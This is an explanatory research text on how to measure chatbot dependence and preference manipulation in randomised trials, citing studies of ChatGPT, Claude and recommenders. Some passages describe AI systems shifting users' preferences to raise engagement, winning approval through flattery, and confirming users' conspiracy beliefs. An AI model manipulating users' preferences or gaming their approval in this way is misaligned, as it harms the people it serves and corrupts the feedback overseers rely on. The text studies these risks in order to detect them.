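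There is little evidence from live systems on how well these methods work. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tested them on an advertising platform. They first gave one model all the traffic for two days to create a reference free of interference, and its cost per click was later 19.58 in local currency. The cost was 9.73 for a model trained on shared data and 10.74 for one trained only on its own data, so separating the data hardly helped. A model trained on its own data plus the other arm's records where it would have bid at least as much came closest to the reference, at 20.02. The test covered one advertiser for three days and the confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking could easily be due to chance.

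### Randomising whole groups

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as countries, schools or workplaces, to an arm. It can reduce interference in a recommender even if the arms share data, because recommendations depend mostly on people with similar tastes, who often belong to the same group. This wouldn't work for a chatbot with a single set of weights, because training on anyone's conversations can change everyone's replies, so each arm would still need its own model. Grouping would also help stop people in different arms from showing each other replies or copying each other's habits, which separate data can't prevent.

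Randomising groups gives a less precise estimate than randomising individuals, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. With m people per group and a correlation of r between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if individuals were randomised. For groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 11 times as large, so a trial with 100,000 people would be about as informative as one that randomised 9,000 people individually.

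In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, grouping removed less bias than separating the data did, but it avoided the error in the opposite direction that training on less data sometimes created.

### Freezing the models

A developer can also stop training both models on the same date, so that neither learns from the other's users. In Si's simulation, this method gave few false alarms. Its estimates were still off from the true effect by 1.1 points on average, because the frozen models never adapted to the data that each formula would have generated.

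This is a serious drawback when testing a restriction on user-facing optimisation, because the adaptation may cause the harm. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a week-long campaign on a short-video platform in which randomly chosen users were more likely to see videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. The researchers think the campaign revealed that users liked celebrity videos, and the recommender then kept showing them. If they are right, a test with a frozen recommender would have detected the immediate rise but missed much of the later increase.

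A compromise is to update the models only at fixed intervals. The developer trains the two models on separate data for a month, releases both on the same day and leaves them unchanged while collecting data for the next pair. The test then includes how the models adapt, and outside researchers have a stable version to inspect each month. However, the developer has to maintain two lines of models and can't release improvements as soon as they are ready.

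Some companies run switchback experiments, which give all users one version and then the other instead of splitting them into groups. This suits effects that fade quickly, but dependence that formed in the first period would carry over into the second.

### Why an arm with 1% of users can mislead

Companies often try a new version on a small share of users first. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

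Bias(ρ) = τₑₓₚ(ρ) − τ*

where

- ρ is the share of users who get the new version;
- τₑₓₚ(ρ) is the effect that the experiment measures at that share;
- τ* is the effect of moving everyone from the old version to the new one.

In the invented example, the trial measured −4 points and the full effect was −20, so the bias was +16.

Separate training data would not remove all of this bias, because a model trained on 1% of users has less opportunity to learn what works on them. If 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation, as in Williams and Carroll's simulations, an arm of 10,000 people would contain only about 200 of them, perhaps too few for the model to learn to single them out. The unrestricted version could then look safe in the trial and become manipulative after launch.

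Other people also adapt to a product once it is widespread. Zheng and Zhao report that tests of a new thumbnail format at the gaming platform Roblox found no significant effect before launch, but analyses after launch found an improvement. They suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format. They give no figures, and other changes around the launch may have contributed to the improvement.

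Raising the share of restricted users in steps, for instance from 1% to 10% and then 50%, can reveal interference between the arms. Experimenters should look at each arm's results as well as the difference between them. In the invented example, the difference is 4 points at every share, but flattery among restricted users falls from 25.8% to 18% as their share rises from 1% to 50%. Without interference, that rate would stay the same.

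### When the treatment is a sequence

In a six-month trial with monthly releases, each participant receives a sequence of treatments. Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects*, provide a notation for this, in which a person's outcome depends on every assignment so far:

Yᵢ,ₜ(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ)

Here Z₁ is person i's assignment in the first month, with 1 for restricted and 0 for unrestricted, and Yᵢ,ₜ is the outcome in month t. Six months allow 64 different sequences, so the experimenters must choose which ones to compare. The effect of having the restriction from the start is Y(1,1,1,1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0,0,0,0), and the effect of introducing it after three months is Y(0,0,0,1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0,0,0,0).

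The assignments can also stand for particular versions. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this for search rankings at Airbnb in *Beyond the Experiment Window*. They want to estimate the total difference over time between switching permanently to a new ranking algorithm and keeping the old one.

If the developer updates the restricted chatbot every month, people assigned to it use a different product in month five than in month one. The trial then estimates the effect of six months under the rule, including all the updates during that time. This is probably what a regulator wants to know. But the trial can't show how much any one update contributed, or how the latest version would affect someone who started with it.

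*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, lists both questions as unsolved. It also cautions that separating the training data can make the system in the trial differ from the launched product, which will learn from everyone. A developer can measure the effect of one update by randomising who receives it within each arm, but this leaves fewer people for each comparison.

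### People who use more than one chatbot

Some people in the restricted arm will also use a rival's unrestricted system, and so receive both treatments. Comparing everyone by the arm they were assigned to, including these people, gives the intention-to-treat effect. This is the effect of one company adopting the restriction when its rivals don't.

Suppose 60% of the people assigned to the restricted version stick with it, and the restriction lowers their dependence on chatbots by 5 points. The other 40% move to a rival that is as habit-forming as the unrestricted version, so their scores don't change. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.6 × (−5) = −3 points. A law that covered every company might have an effect closer to −5 points.

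Dividing −3 by 0.6 recovers the −5, but only if the rival leaves people as dependent as the unrestricted version would have. If the rival is worse and raises their scores by 2 points, the intention-to-treat effect is −2.2. Dividing that by 0.6 gives about −3.7, which isn't the effect on either group.

Participants' use of rival chatbots can also change during a trial. *Finite Population Inference for Factorial Designs and Panel Experiments with Imperfect Compliance* (2026) classifies participants separately in each period, as people who would take the treatment whatever their assignment, people who would never take it, or people who do as assigned. A participant might use only the restricted chatbot in January and spend most evenings with a rival by March, so experimenters need to ask about other chatbots every month or get permission to log their use. Questions about dependence should also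 cover all chatbots, because someone who has moved entirely to a rival would otherwise appear to be no longer dependent.

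## Measuring dependence and problematic use

The trials described so far compare arms on a dependence score. Ideally, that score would rise when a chatbot becomes harder to give up, but not when it only becomes more useful. Many questionnaires mix the two. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used words such as "dependence" and "addiction" for compulsive use, handing one's thinking over to AI and emotional attachment. One study of learners defined dependence by behaviour, but its questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". People may agree with the second statement simply because ChatGPT finds information well.

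### What the questionnaires measure

Emotional dependence scales measure distress at being apart from a chatbot and the feeling of needing it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, scored this from 1 to 5 in a trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. After a week of use, the average was 1.45 (SD 0.73). The average on a separate measure of problematic use was 1.20 (SD 0.35). Most people scored close to the minimum of 1, so a restriction could lower the scores of only a minority. A difference of 0.2 SD in emotional dependence is about 0.15 points, the same as if 15% of people moved by one point and the rest didn't change.

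For problematic use, Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven instruments, most of them with only a study or two behind them. Three of them show how much the content varies:

| Scale | What the items cover | Scoring | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (11 items) | Preoccupation, loss of control, damage to daily life | Total, 11 to 55 | 1,040 adults in Taiwan; 391 adults for a Turkish version |
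| Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale (5 items) | Vulnerability, worry about performance, keeping up an image, seeking approval, fear of becoming obsolete | Total, 5 to 25 | 528 university students |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI scale (6 items) | Preoccupation, loss of control, escape from bad moods, growing use, discomfort without it, conflict with daily life | Average, 1 to 5 | 677 people for a version about generative AI |

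The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is modelled on the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder. People who used ChatGPT for longer and people with more symptoms of depression scored higher, and scores were fairly stable when the same people answered again. Vasiliu describes four possible answers to each of the 11 items, which would give a maximum score of 44, not 55, so trial teams should take the scoring from the original questionnaire.

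The Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale is a poor choice for a trial of a restriction because its items mostly concern anxiety about keeping up, and even someone who has never used a chatbot can fear becoming obsolete. Dagnino and colleagues nevertheless list five other studies that used it.

The six-item scale is closer to what a trial needs. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* gives this example item: "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI [generative AI] without success". Another item, from *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, concerns an urge to use it more and more. In the sample of 677, people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others (the scale's internal consistency was 0.85, where the maximum is 1).

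When researchers call these scales validated, they mostly mean that the scales are internally consistent. They also use factor analysis, which checks whether answers vary together as the scale's design implies. The largest such study, *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covered 19,484 Chinese school students. But a set of questions about enthusiasm for chatbots could pass the same checks. For a trial, it matters more whether high scorers really struggle to stop, and whether a person's score changes when their dependence does. Surveying each person only once can't establish whether scores change with dependence, however many people take part.

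### Loneliness and wellbeing scales

Trials of chatbots often include four older questionnaires unrelated to AI. The short UCLA scale measures how lonely people feel, and the six-item Lubben scale measures how many relatives and friends they see or could turn to. The WHO-5 measures general wellbeing, and a four-item questionnaire screens for depression and anxiety by combining questions from the PHQ and GAD. Researchers have tested all four far more thoroughly than any chatbot scale.

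Loneliness, low mood and social withdrawal are possible consequences of dependence, but measuring them doesn't establish whether someone is dependent. A widower may be lonely for reasons unrelated to his chatbot, and a student may be cheerful and sociable but unable to write an email without one. Loneliness can also lead someone to start using a chatbot. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. These figures don't show whether the students were dependent on Replika.

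The four questionnaires also overlap. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave them to British adults and found that answers on depression, anxiety and wellbeing went together, as did answers on loneliness and social connection. They therefore analysed one score for emotional health and one for social health, which gives fewer chances of a false positive than testing the four scales separately.

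### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish the pleasure a person gets from something (liking) from the drive to seek it out (wanting). The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can come to crave gambling machines while enjoying them less and less. If a person's desire to use a chatbot grows while their enjoyment of it shrinks, enjoyment can't explain the growing desire. The combination is therefore a possible sign of dependence, which is wanting out of proportion to benefit.

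Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting over four weeks, as 2,028 people talked on weekdays to versions of a chatbot with different degrees of relationship-seeking behaviour. They measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking participants once a week how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They then estimated each person's trend on each measure. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Liking rose but wanting did not for 13.8%, and wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0%.

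The 23% figure does not show that this share of people were becoming dependent. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a trivial fall in liking counts as much as a steep one, and the trend in wanting was based on only four weekly ratings. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad about losing something without craving it. Participants rated the warmer chatbots as about equally helpful throughout the month, so a fall in enjoyment does not necessarily mean a fall in benefit.

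Novelty also wears off in good friendships while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues considered whether this explained their results, but argued that people in a deepening friendship should feel better understood over time, and their participants felt less understood.

Comparing the trial arms is more informative than looking at the raw percentage, because noisy ratings misclassify some people in every arm. A future trial could improve the measure by asking directly about urges to use the chatbot, adding a monthly question about benefit, and running long enough to tell a trend from a bad week.

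### What people do

Researchers can use behaviour, rather than self-reported feelings, to gauge how hard a chatbot is to give up. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye did so in unpaid time. About 44% chose to say goodbye. They had rated their sadness at 65.6 out of 100 on average, against 35.9 among those who left, which suggests that the choice is related to attachment.

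Politeness also explains some goodbyes, since some people said goodbye after a single session. Goodbyes were fairly common among people who had used the coldest version, and 15.8% of those users felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for other versions. People evidently said goodbye for different reasons, so the goodbye rate alone is a poor measure of dependence.

Product changes are a rougher test of distress at an ending. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes a companion app's personality. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described grief and anger, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. But people also grieve for things that were good for them, so distress shows that a bond existed but not whether it was harmful.

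Experimenters can also measure how quickly people return after an outage or a planned pause. A quick return alone is ambiguous, because it may only show that the tool is useful, as when an accountant goes back to a spreadsheet. Returning after saying they wanted to stay away is stronger evidence of dependence. A trial could let users set their own limit, such as no chatbot after 11 p.m., and then check the logs to see whether they keep to it.

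Failed attempts to cut down are probably the most direct sign that stopping is hard. Vasiliu describes a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 65.8% reported such failures. Trials should compare the share of everyone assigned to each arm who tried to cut down and failed. Looking only at those who tried would undo the randomisation, because the chatbot may influence who tries. A very flattering chatbot might persuade its most dependent users that they have no reason to cut down. A low rate of failed attempts is therefore reassuring only if people feel free to try.

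In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues asked people what they would pay for a month's access to a chatbot, between £0 and £30. To measure how hard the chatbot is to give up, experimenters can instead ask each person for the smallest payment they would accept to go without it for a month. A computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the person's figure, they stop using the chatbot for the month and receive the amount offered; otherwise they carry on as before. Under this rule, people do best by naming their true figure.

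A user may demand a high price to give up a chatbot because it is useful to them. A translator who earns an extra £400 a month with a chatbot's help should demand at least £400 to go without it for a month. Experimenters should therefore also ask about benefits, and check whether the price rises over the months while the benefits stay the same, which could indicate dependence.

### Measures from chat logs

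A developer can also look for dependence in the conversations themselves. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers that each use a language model to label one kind of emotional cue. Five label whole conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 look for narrower cues in either the user's behaviour or the chatbot's, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name.

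Separating the chatbot's cues from the user's is important in a trial because the chatbot's cues show whether the restriction changed its behaviour, while the user's are closer to an outcome. However, the two influence each other. If a restricted chatbot asks fewer personal questions, users will mention loneliness less often, even if they are just as lonely.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed attempt to define what to look for. Its taxonomy treats reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which may be harmless. Reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises from the relationship with the AI. The taxonomy lists 14 behaviours for overreliance and 35 kinds of harm.

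Human annotators looked for the 14 overreliance behaviours and the listed harms in 114 conversation histories donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one behaviour in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 10.5%. Sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion made up 62% of the instances of these behaviours, and neither shows that a user would find it hard to stop using the AI. The list of harms includes dependency and attachment, so overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition.

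Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. For 12 behaviours, at least one setup scored 0.70 or more. The highest score for emotional dependence was 0.78, and the highest for deferring to the AI's emotional judgement was 0.93. The models never detected compulsive return or users saying they didn't need to talk to others, but the annotators had found only one example of the first and five of the second.

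The scores come from test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the real conversations, emotional dependence appeared in only 1.4% of users' messages, and when a behaviour is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If the classifier found 78% of real cases in the test and 78% of its flags were correct, then among 10,000 real messages it would find about 110 of the 140 cases but could also raise about 530 false alarms, leaving only one flag in six correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because half of the negative test messages showed some other overreliance behaviour, which made them unusually easy to mistake for the target behaviour. If all the false alarms came from such messages, there would be only about 90 false alarms, and just over half the flags would be correct.

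False alarms are a bigger problem if they are more common in one chatbot's conversations than in the other's, but even equal rates make a real difference between the arms look smaller. Human graders who don't know which arm a conversation came from should therefore check a random sample from each.

If the sign of compulsive return is when people come back, experimenters can't detect it from the text of transcripts alone and need timestamps. Only 63 people in the donated data had usable timestamps, and half of their histories covered no more than about two and a half hours.

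### Threats to validity

A heavy user may simply be benefiting from the product. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* argues that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which deeply involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually. A trial should therefore record hours of use to describe what people did, but should not count them as harm by themselves.

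Self-reports have a different weakness because the chatbot can change how people understand the questions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who talked to warmer versions came to see the AI as more of a friend, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Someone who sees a chatbot as a friend may find it natural to report missing it, while someone with the same habits who sees it as a tool may find the question silly. A chatbot may also lead users to underreport problems by repeatedly telling them that their relationship with it is healthy.

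Experimenters can check whether the two arms use the scale differently by describing the same fictional user to everyone and asking how dependent that person is. If the arms rate that person differently, they are probably also using the scale differently when they rate themselves. Questions about events also help, because "On how many nights last week did you lose sleep because you were using a chatbot?" leaves less room for reinterpretation than "Do you feel dependent?" A partner or friend can sometimes confirm answers about events.

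Designers of AI dependence scales often adapt a smartphone or social media addiction scale by replacing the name of the technology. Dagnino and colleagues found one study that took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Vasiliu warns that this approach is circular because a questionnaire full of addiction symptoms will produce results that look like addiction. Another dependence scale includes an item about feeling anxious or uncomfortable when unable to use AI chatbots. A programmer with a deadline would agree with it without necessarily being addicted, as would most office workers if the item were about email.

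### The dispute over addiction

Some researchers think problematic chatbot use should be called addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 334 Reddit posts with six standard components of addiction. They describe people addicted to escapist role-play, to artificial companions and to endless chains of questions. They think chatbots that instantly grant almost any request may be partly to blame, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour a behavioural addiction framework, and link intensive use to psychosis in vulnerable people.

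Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers, all modelled on the same idol, while his sleep and work suffered. He improved within about ten days after he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two sisterly characters and drop the romance.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors are more sceptical. In their review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan describes, they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Their definitions of attachment and problematic use are demanding, and being fond of a chatbot and using it often meets neither. Attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing confidence from them to explore the world and suffering when separated. Problematic use means losing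 control, letting the habit take priority over other things, or carrying on despite conflict and real harm.

The papers on each side disagree less than their titles suggest. People who post on Reddit about being addicted are a self-selected group, so their accounts can show that some users struggle badly, but not how many do or whether the chatbot caused it. The sceptical review is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because it covers only a dozen studies and does not claim to have found them all, and its original search records were lost. The wider literature doesn't settle the matter either. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rates 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as only moderate.

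A trial can test a restriction without settling whether problematic chatbot use counts as addiction. If more people in the unrestricted arm lose sleep because of chatbot use and fail to cut down, the restriction prevented harm.

### A defensible set of outcomes

The primary outcome should be the share of people assigned to each arm who report both loss of control and damage six months later. Loss of control means having tried and failed to cut down in the past month. Damage means that chatbot use harmed their sleep, work, relationships or health in the same month. Requiring both excludes people who use the chatbot heavily but are content, and people who failed to cut down but came to no harm. A share also suits harm that falls on a few people, although yes-or-no outcomes usually need more participants than average scores do.

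Neither main psychiatric manual recognises a disorder of chatbot use, so researchers have no diagnosis to set the cut-off against. Before the trial, they should interview some people who meet the two conditions and some who don't, and check that the answers match what has happened in their lives.

A six-month survey gives habits time to form and matches the estimand proposed earlier. Participants should answer the same questions about all chatbots before assignment, and again at one and three months. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use. In a test of a restriction, the arms may already differ by then, so adjusting for those scores could remove part of the effect. The six-month survey should also take place while participants still have access and don't expect to lose it, to avoid the sadness seen in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' study.

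The average score on the six-item scale, the liking and wanting trends, the price to stop and the wellbeing questionnaires can all be secondary outcomes. They help explain a result, but if the team tests twenty outcomes and there is no real effect, on average one will look significant by chance. The team should therefore name the primary outcome publicly before the trial begins.

A reasonable threshold for harm is one extra case per 100 people, for instance 3% in the unrestricted arm against 2% in the restricted one. For a chatbot with ten million users, that would be 100,000 extra cases. Epidemiologists call this a number needed to harm of 100, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk (0.03 − 0.02). Kirk and colleagues estimated a figure of 23 for their warmer chatbots compared with their colder ones, but they counted people who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less, which is a much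 milder sign. The threshold of 100 is a value judgement, and a regulator might reasonably be stricter with a product for teenagers.

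## Measuring preference manipulation

Preference manipulation is hard to measure because when a system can change what people want, their later satisfaction can't show that the change was good for them. If a companion app talks a man out of joining a choir, he then judges the app by preferences it helped to give him. A chatbot that made its users want only more of the chatbot would get excellent ratings. A dependence score may also miss the problem, because someone's wishes can change without the chatbot becoming hard to give up.

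### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Asking people what they want before they start using a chatbot and again six months later can't show on its own whether the chatbot changed their preferences, because preferences also drift as people change jobs, make friends and get older. In Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

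A randomised control group supplies the missing baseline, because its members live through the same months. The effect on preferences is then

(treatment after − treatment before) − (control after − control before)

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used this formula in an experiment with 200 American adults. Participants read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. They wrote advice on each one and then completed a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The control group instead read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

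The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal goals, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 SD. By the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small lasting effect, but most of the shift was clearly temporary. A trial of a restriction should therefore measure preferences both immediately after a person's last conversation and some days later. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how far their values had moved, so user ratings would not have revealed the shift.

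### Measuring the departure from a neutral policy

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to forecast such effects before a company releases a system. They studied recommenders, which choose the videos or posts that people see. Ideally, they would compare a recommender's effect with how people's preferences would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. As an approximation, they use a neutral policy that recommends items at random. Their measure of the departure from it is

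D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ(tested) − xₜ · uₜ(neutral)]

where

- t is the time step, and Σₜ means adding up over all the steps;
- xₜ is the item a person chooses while using the tested system, described by a list of features;
- uₜ(tested) is how much the person values each feature at that time, having used the tested system;
- uₜ(neutral) is how much the same person would have valued each feature under the neutral policy;
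- the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives the value of the item to the person;
- E is the average over people and over chance.

Suppose the man with the companion app chats with it once a week for three weeks, and the value he places on a chat rises from 0.4 to 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.9. Suppose also that under a neutral policy the three weekly values would have been 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so D is 0.7. Using his starting value of 0.4 as the baseline throughout would give 0.9, which wrongly includes some drift that would have happened anyway.

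A company can observe choices but not preferences, so the team trained a model to estimate a user's preferences from what the user has seen and chosen so far. They assume that people are more likely to choose items they value more, which lets them use the estimate to predict the user's next choice and check the prediction against the real one. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulate a choice from its suggestions, add that choice to the user's history, estimate the preferences again and repeat.

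They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew:

| Simulated recommender | Value of chosen items under the preferences it produced | Value of the same items under neutral preferences | Departure (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the next choice | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Optimised for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Optimised for the long term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

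The second recommender had the highest engagement, but its users chose items they would have disliked if their preferences had developed under the neutral policy. The penalty removed most of the departure from those neutral-policy preferences and reduced engagement by about 30%.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, so their results don't show how often real recommenders do it. The forecasts were also rough. The trained model estimated the second recommender's departure at 3.53 when the true figure was 8.58, although it still ranked the penalised version as safer.

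The measure also covers only the features of items that people choose. In the example, D includes the man's growing taste for chatting but not his fading wish to sing, because the app never offered him a choir. Researchers running a trial should ask participants directly what they want outside the system.

A randomised trial lets experimenters observe the neutral path instead of forecasting it, but they have to decide what counts as neutral. A chatbot that gave random replies would be useless. A frozen model that was not trained on user signals is a suitable baseline for measuring what the optimisation adds. Comparison with a group that has no chatbot measures the effect of the whole product, including anything useful that people learn from it.

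Experimenters should also compare how widely preferences vary in each arm. If a chatbot makes half its users more ambitious and the other half less, the average may not change.

### When the system can change the person who judges it

Even after measuring how far preferences moved, evaluators still have to decide which preferences to use when judging the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem mathematically. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the system does. In the paper's model, the rule depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system can change.

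In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so he rates the first showing −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises this total over three or more steps will therefore convert him, while one that looks only one step ahead will not show him the theories.

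This supports the proposal to shorten the reward horizon, but Carroll and colleagues also give an example where it backfires. Clickbait earns a click now and costs the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement a system should maximise and find a weakness in each:

| Whose judgement the system maximises | Main weakness |
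|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early preferences get locked in |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often the system can only do nothing |
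| The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| One chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must prefer the system to no system | Often the system can only do nothing |

They liken standard training on human feedback to the second rule, because people judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have influenced their judgment.

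The last rule suggests a strict test for a trial, which is to ask people whether they would welcome a change before it happens and ask again afterwards. If they approve both times, it is hard to call the change manipulation. If their answers conflict, as Bob's would, a control group can't show which answer to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also result from influence we would welcome. Bob could instead be a man who hates exercise until a coaching app gets him started. An experiment could show that the app changed him, but not whether he had learned something or been manipulated.

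### Whom people turn to after a month of ChatGPT

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the four-week ChatGPT trial and argues that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that one good experience makes people more likely to turn to AI again. The 981 participants said at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or an AI. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics for five minutes a day, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could discuss anything, the figures were a 5.4% fall and a 9.5% rise. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

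These are before-and-after changes, and Shi and colleagues report no statistical tests between the groups. But topics were assigned at random, so the non-personal group controls for the time of year and for growing used to ChatGPT, and neither is likely to explain the shifts in the other groups. The researchers conclude that ordinary use is enough to redirect people towards AI. Their evidence comes mainly from the open-ended group, since non-personal conversations, which most resemble everyday tasks, had almost no effect.

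The trial also shows why experimenters should measure preferences separately from dependence. Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than the open-ended group. Yet their preference for human support had fallen more than that group's.

Other trials have found shifts in where people seek advice and in their demand for AI companionship. Such shifts can be reasonable. Shi and colleagues think good experiences change people's beliefs about what AI can do, and participants in their trial may have found ChatGPT a better listener than they expected. The shift would look more like manipulation if ChatGPT had won people over by flattering them or criticising their friends. Every group used GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the trial whether optimising for user approval contributed.

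### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such influence outside a trial. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and their collaborators analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop reflecting their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each harm. For example, a user who repeatedly asks Claude whether their partner is a bad person, and accepts every verdict, is letting Claude make a value judgement for them.

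A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| Potential harm | Severe cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Claude confirms that a user is being watched by a conspiracy |
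| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | A user leaves moral decisions to Claude |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | A user lets Claude make decisions in many areas of life |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

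More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a weak check on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones. The first filter also discarded at least a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The rates are therefore rough estimates, and they apply only to Claude.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements against their own values. The researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are not surprising. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated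 their conversations highly.

This is direct evidence that approval can accompany harmful influence, but it doesn't show that the influence caused the approval. People who want reassurance about a relationship may rate any sympathetic reply highly. Sharma and colleagues did not have the same users' ratings of a less disempowering answer for comparison.

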